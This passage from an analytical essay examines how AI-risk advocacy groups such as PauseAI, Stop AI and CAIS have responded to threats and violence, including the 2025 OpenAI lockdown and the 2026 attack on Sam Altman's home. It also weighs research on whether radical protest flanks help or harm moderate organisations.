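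Stop AI went on to use tactics that PauseAI had refused to allow. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's office, and he later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. These protests were nonviolent, and an AI-risk advocate recalls in *You can't trust violence* that Stop AI had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start and that its members liked to cite a book by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on why civil resistance works.

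Stop AI also kept its distance from the rest of the field. Transformer reported that one protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust that helps govern Anthropic. Another protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, and the group criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky online. Stop AI evidently did not see itself as the militant wing of a movement it shared with PauseAI and MIRI.

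### The alert at OpenAI in November 2025

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside because it had information that someone from Stop AI had expressed interest in harming employees. According to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, police had received a call that morning about a man allegedly making threats near the office. A senior member of OpenAI's security team later said there was no sign of an active threat.

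Stop AI then named the man as Kirchner, its co-founder. It said in a public statement that he had assaulted another member that week for refusing him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. The victim feared that he might get a weapon. Stop AI blocked his access to the money, expelled him, and warned the police and the AI companies, although it knew of no specific threat. Transformer wrote that the assaulted member had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons, a stronger claim than the statement makes. According to Futurism, members later told The Atlantic that they feared more for his health than for the public's safety. He was still missing in April 2026, and his intentions remain unclear.

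Stop AI put the safety of the companies' employees ahead of its own reputation by warning the companies. But it ended the statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to be afraid.

PauseAI US condemned the threat and described the rules it uses to prevent anything similar. Its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. At protests, organisers turn away signs with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence. One volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement.

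PauseAI US also said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". Transformer reported this claim, but also reported that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with Kirchner, the man behind the alert. Both are accurate, because Kirchner was using the name "No AGI" at the time and Stop AI did not yet exist. PauseAI US disclosed the protest in its own statement, giving the date as 12 February 2024 and describing it as a legal event that PauseAI US had mostly organised. Without that disclosure, its denial would have been true but misleading, and critics could have accused it of hiding the protest.

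### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with a Molotov cocktail. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

Some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he had no role in the group and had attended no events. He had joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also admitted that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, a routine step when banning someone, but had stopped once the group realised that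 investigators might need them.

Goldman quotes a December 2025 message in which the suspect wrote that it was "time to actually act". Someone recruiting for a march could have written the same thing, so a moderator can tell little from such posts.

He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would. Elmore pointed out that the Discord server belonged to the global PauseAI and that PauseAI US organises its volunteers elsewhere. That distinction matters for deciding who was responsible, but few people who read "PauseAI" in a headline will know about it.

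Other AI-risk organisations condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). But Transformer found people on Reddit and Instagram joking about the attack, and one asking how to contribute to a bail fund. Much of this approval seems to have come from people who resent technology billionaires rather than people who study extinction risk. A group that recruits from general anger at AI companies may therefore need stricter rules on violence than one that recruits only people worried about superintelligence.

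### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. She accepted that Elmore never advocates it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating groups that want to regulate technology with groups that want to destroy it. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. In his view, the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who opposed new machinery, turned to violence because nobody listened to them.

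PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The evidence for this is thin. The suspect had found two groups that offered peaceful ways to act, and apparently took up neither. But a single case is equally weak evidence that warnings of extinction cause violence, because a great many people have heard them without attacking anyone. Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not led to the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

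*You can't trust violence* also uses environmentalism as a reassuring example, but it mentions a worrying one too. People who bombed abortion clinics believed they were preventing murder. Someone convinced that an AI company is about to kill everyone could reason the same way, so groups that warn of extinction need to explain why violence would not prevent it.

The advocate argues that attacks would help critics discredit the movement, give governments grounds to suppress dissent, and lead states to treat AI as a security matter. Treating AI this way would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder, which would especially hurt groups that want a treaty. Violence would also frighten employees of AI companies, whose warnings are among the movement's best evidence. During the November alert, OpenAI told its staff to take off their badges before leaving the building. Fewer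 employees might have signed "Pacing the Frontier" eight months later if they had thought the people asking for a slowdown were dangerous.

### CAIS and John Sherman

Careless language can also force a group to cut ties with someone who has no violent plans. In 2025 CAIS hired the podcast host John Sherman as its director of public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. CAIS said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that shutting AI down would be a reasonable reaction once the public learned that companies were risking their lives.

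His explanation is plausible, but CAIS could hardly keep him as a spokesman, because it is best known for a statement signed by the heads of the companies whose buildings he had talked about burning. He had made the remarks before CAIS hired him, so a closer check of his podcast might have avoided the episode. CAIS protected its name without stopping Sherman from campaigning, and he now argues for a broad movement through his own organisation.

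### How a radical group can help or hurt a moderate one

The radical flank of a movement is the part with more extreme demands or tactics. It helps moderate groups if it makes them look reasonable by contrast, and harms them if people's dislike of the radicals spreads to them. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate Black civil-rights organisations in the United States had received more money from white donors as radical ones emerged. But researchers can rarely tell from historical cases which change caused the other, because radicals may escalate when they see moderates getting all the attention.

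*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, designed to separate cause from effect. Participants first read about an activist group, and the researchers randomly varied its tactics and aims. They then read about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone.

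The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had first read about radical tactics, and 5.01 among those who had read about peaceful ones. The second, with 1,656 people, was about climate change and used a 100-point scale. Support averaged 73.2 after radical tactics and 69.3 after peaceful ones, and willingness to act for the moderate group averaged 53.1 after radical tactics and 48.9 after peaceful ones.

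Both differences in support are about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than a random person from the other condition about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the animal-rights experiment, the radical group's tactics reduced its own support by almost a point, about four times the moderate group's small gain.

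Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. The researchers suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) tests for the same effect during a real campaign. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample before the protests and 1,415 of the same people afterwards, asking about Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation. An earlier account, Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support*, gives the figures in more detail.

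The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. For each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil, people's support for Friends of the Earth tended to rise by 0.09 points and their identification with it by 0.14 points. But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the link is causal, the protests account for a rise in support of only about 0.02 points, about a third of the actual rise of 0.06.

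The rest may have come from COP27, a UN climate summit held at the same time. People who followed the news closely could also have learned more about both groups, which would create a link without one group helping the other. The survey may have sharpened the contrast by asking about the two together. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to slightly lower support for climate policies, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

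The two papers are not fully independent, since Brent Simpson worked on both. A larger experiment also contradicts them. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, researchers showed each of 8,001 French citizens either no protest or one protest, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate group.

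### Why results from climate protests may not apply to AI

These studies cover very different kinds of action. Just Stop Oil's M25 protest was illegal and very disruptive, but it was not an attack on people, so the study of it doesn't measure the effect of violence. Simpson and colleagues described radical tactics that combined disruption or property damage with violence or calls for violence, so their results can't show which part helped the moderate group. None of the researchers tested the effect of an attack on someone's home.

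AI-risk groups also differ on which protest tactics they accept. PauseAI rejects even peaceful obstruction, while Stop AI accepts it but counts property damage as violence. *You can't trust violence* supports this wider definition of violence, because attacks on property can escalate or injure people by accident, and because a movement that the public considers violent can't repair its image by arguing about what the word means.

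A radical flank probably also helps most when people can easily tell the groups apart. About 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been a familiar name in Britain for decades. Social Change Lab suggests that the effect may work best in large movements of this kind. PauseAI and Stop AI have confusingly similar names, and many people will first hear of them in the same article about an attack. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents convince the public that two groups are closely aligned, the benefit could shrink or turn into harm.

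The studies also measured the views of the general public. ControlAI depends on meetings with politicians, who may refuse to meet after an attack even if opinion polls haven't changed.

### Different demands without a shared name

The moderate groups in the experiments gained support without working with the radical ones, so PauseAI would have nothing obvious to gain from cooperating with Stop AI, and cooperation would make the two harder to tell apart. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more if they openly disown the radicals. PauseAI US could do this convincingly because it had rejected illegal tactics long before the November alert.

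Lawful groups already make a range of demands, from Encode's transparency laws to MIRI's ban, so an AI-risk organisation should not need a group like Stop AI to look moderate. If such a range helps, it probably does so in negotiations with legislators, who may find an off-switch law modest after reading a bill to ban superintelligence. Neither radical-flank paper tested this. Each lawful group can publish its own demand and explain how it differs from the others.

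Groups can also share a concern without promoting one another. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* suggests that radical and moderate climate groups may both benefit from highlighting similar grievances. AI-risk organisations could do this by citing the same scientists as Stop AI, without reposting its material or lending it their logo.

AI-risk organisations should be careful with PauseAI's warning about desperate people acting alone. It is a reasonable case for organising, but if a lobbyist used it in a meeting, it could sound like a threat that violence will follow unless the politician agrees, and a group that rejects violence can't use other people's violence as leverage.

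Membership rules are fairly easy to enforce among volunteers, but much harder on a public forum. PauseAI could ask newcomers to accept a nonviolence agreement before they post, as PauseAI US does with its volunteers. This wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would give moderators a clear reason to remove people earlier. Closing the forum would better protect the group's reputation, but worried people would lose a place to find peaceful ways to act.

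Shared events make it even harder to keep this distance. In March 2026 Elmore and Nate Soares of MIRI both spoke at Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco organised by Michaël Trazzi, and Stop AI took part. PauseAI US says it doesn't work with Stop AI, which is consistent with this event because an outsider ran it, but a single photograph could have shown both groups' signs. Before accepting such an invitation, a speaker could ask the organiser to require everyone present to act legally and nonviolently, and agree in advance to leave if anyone breaks the rule.
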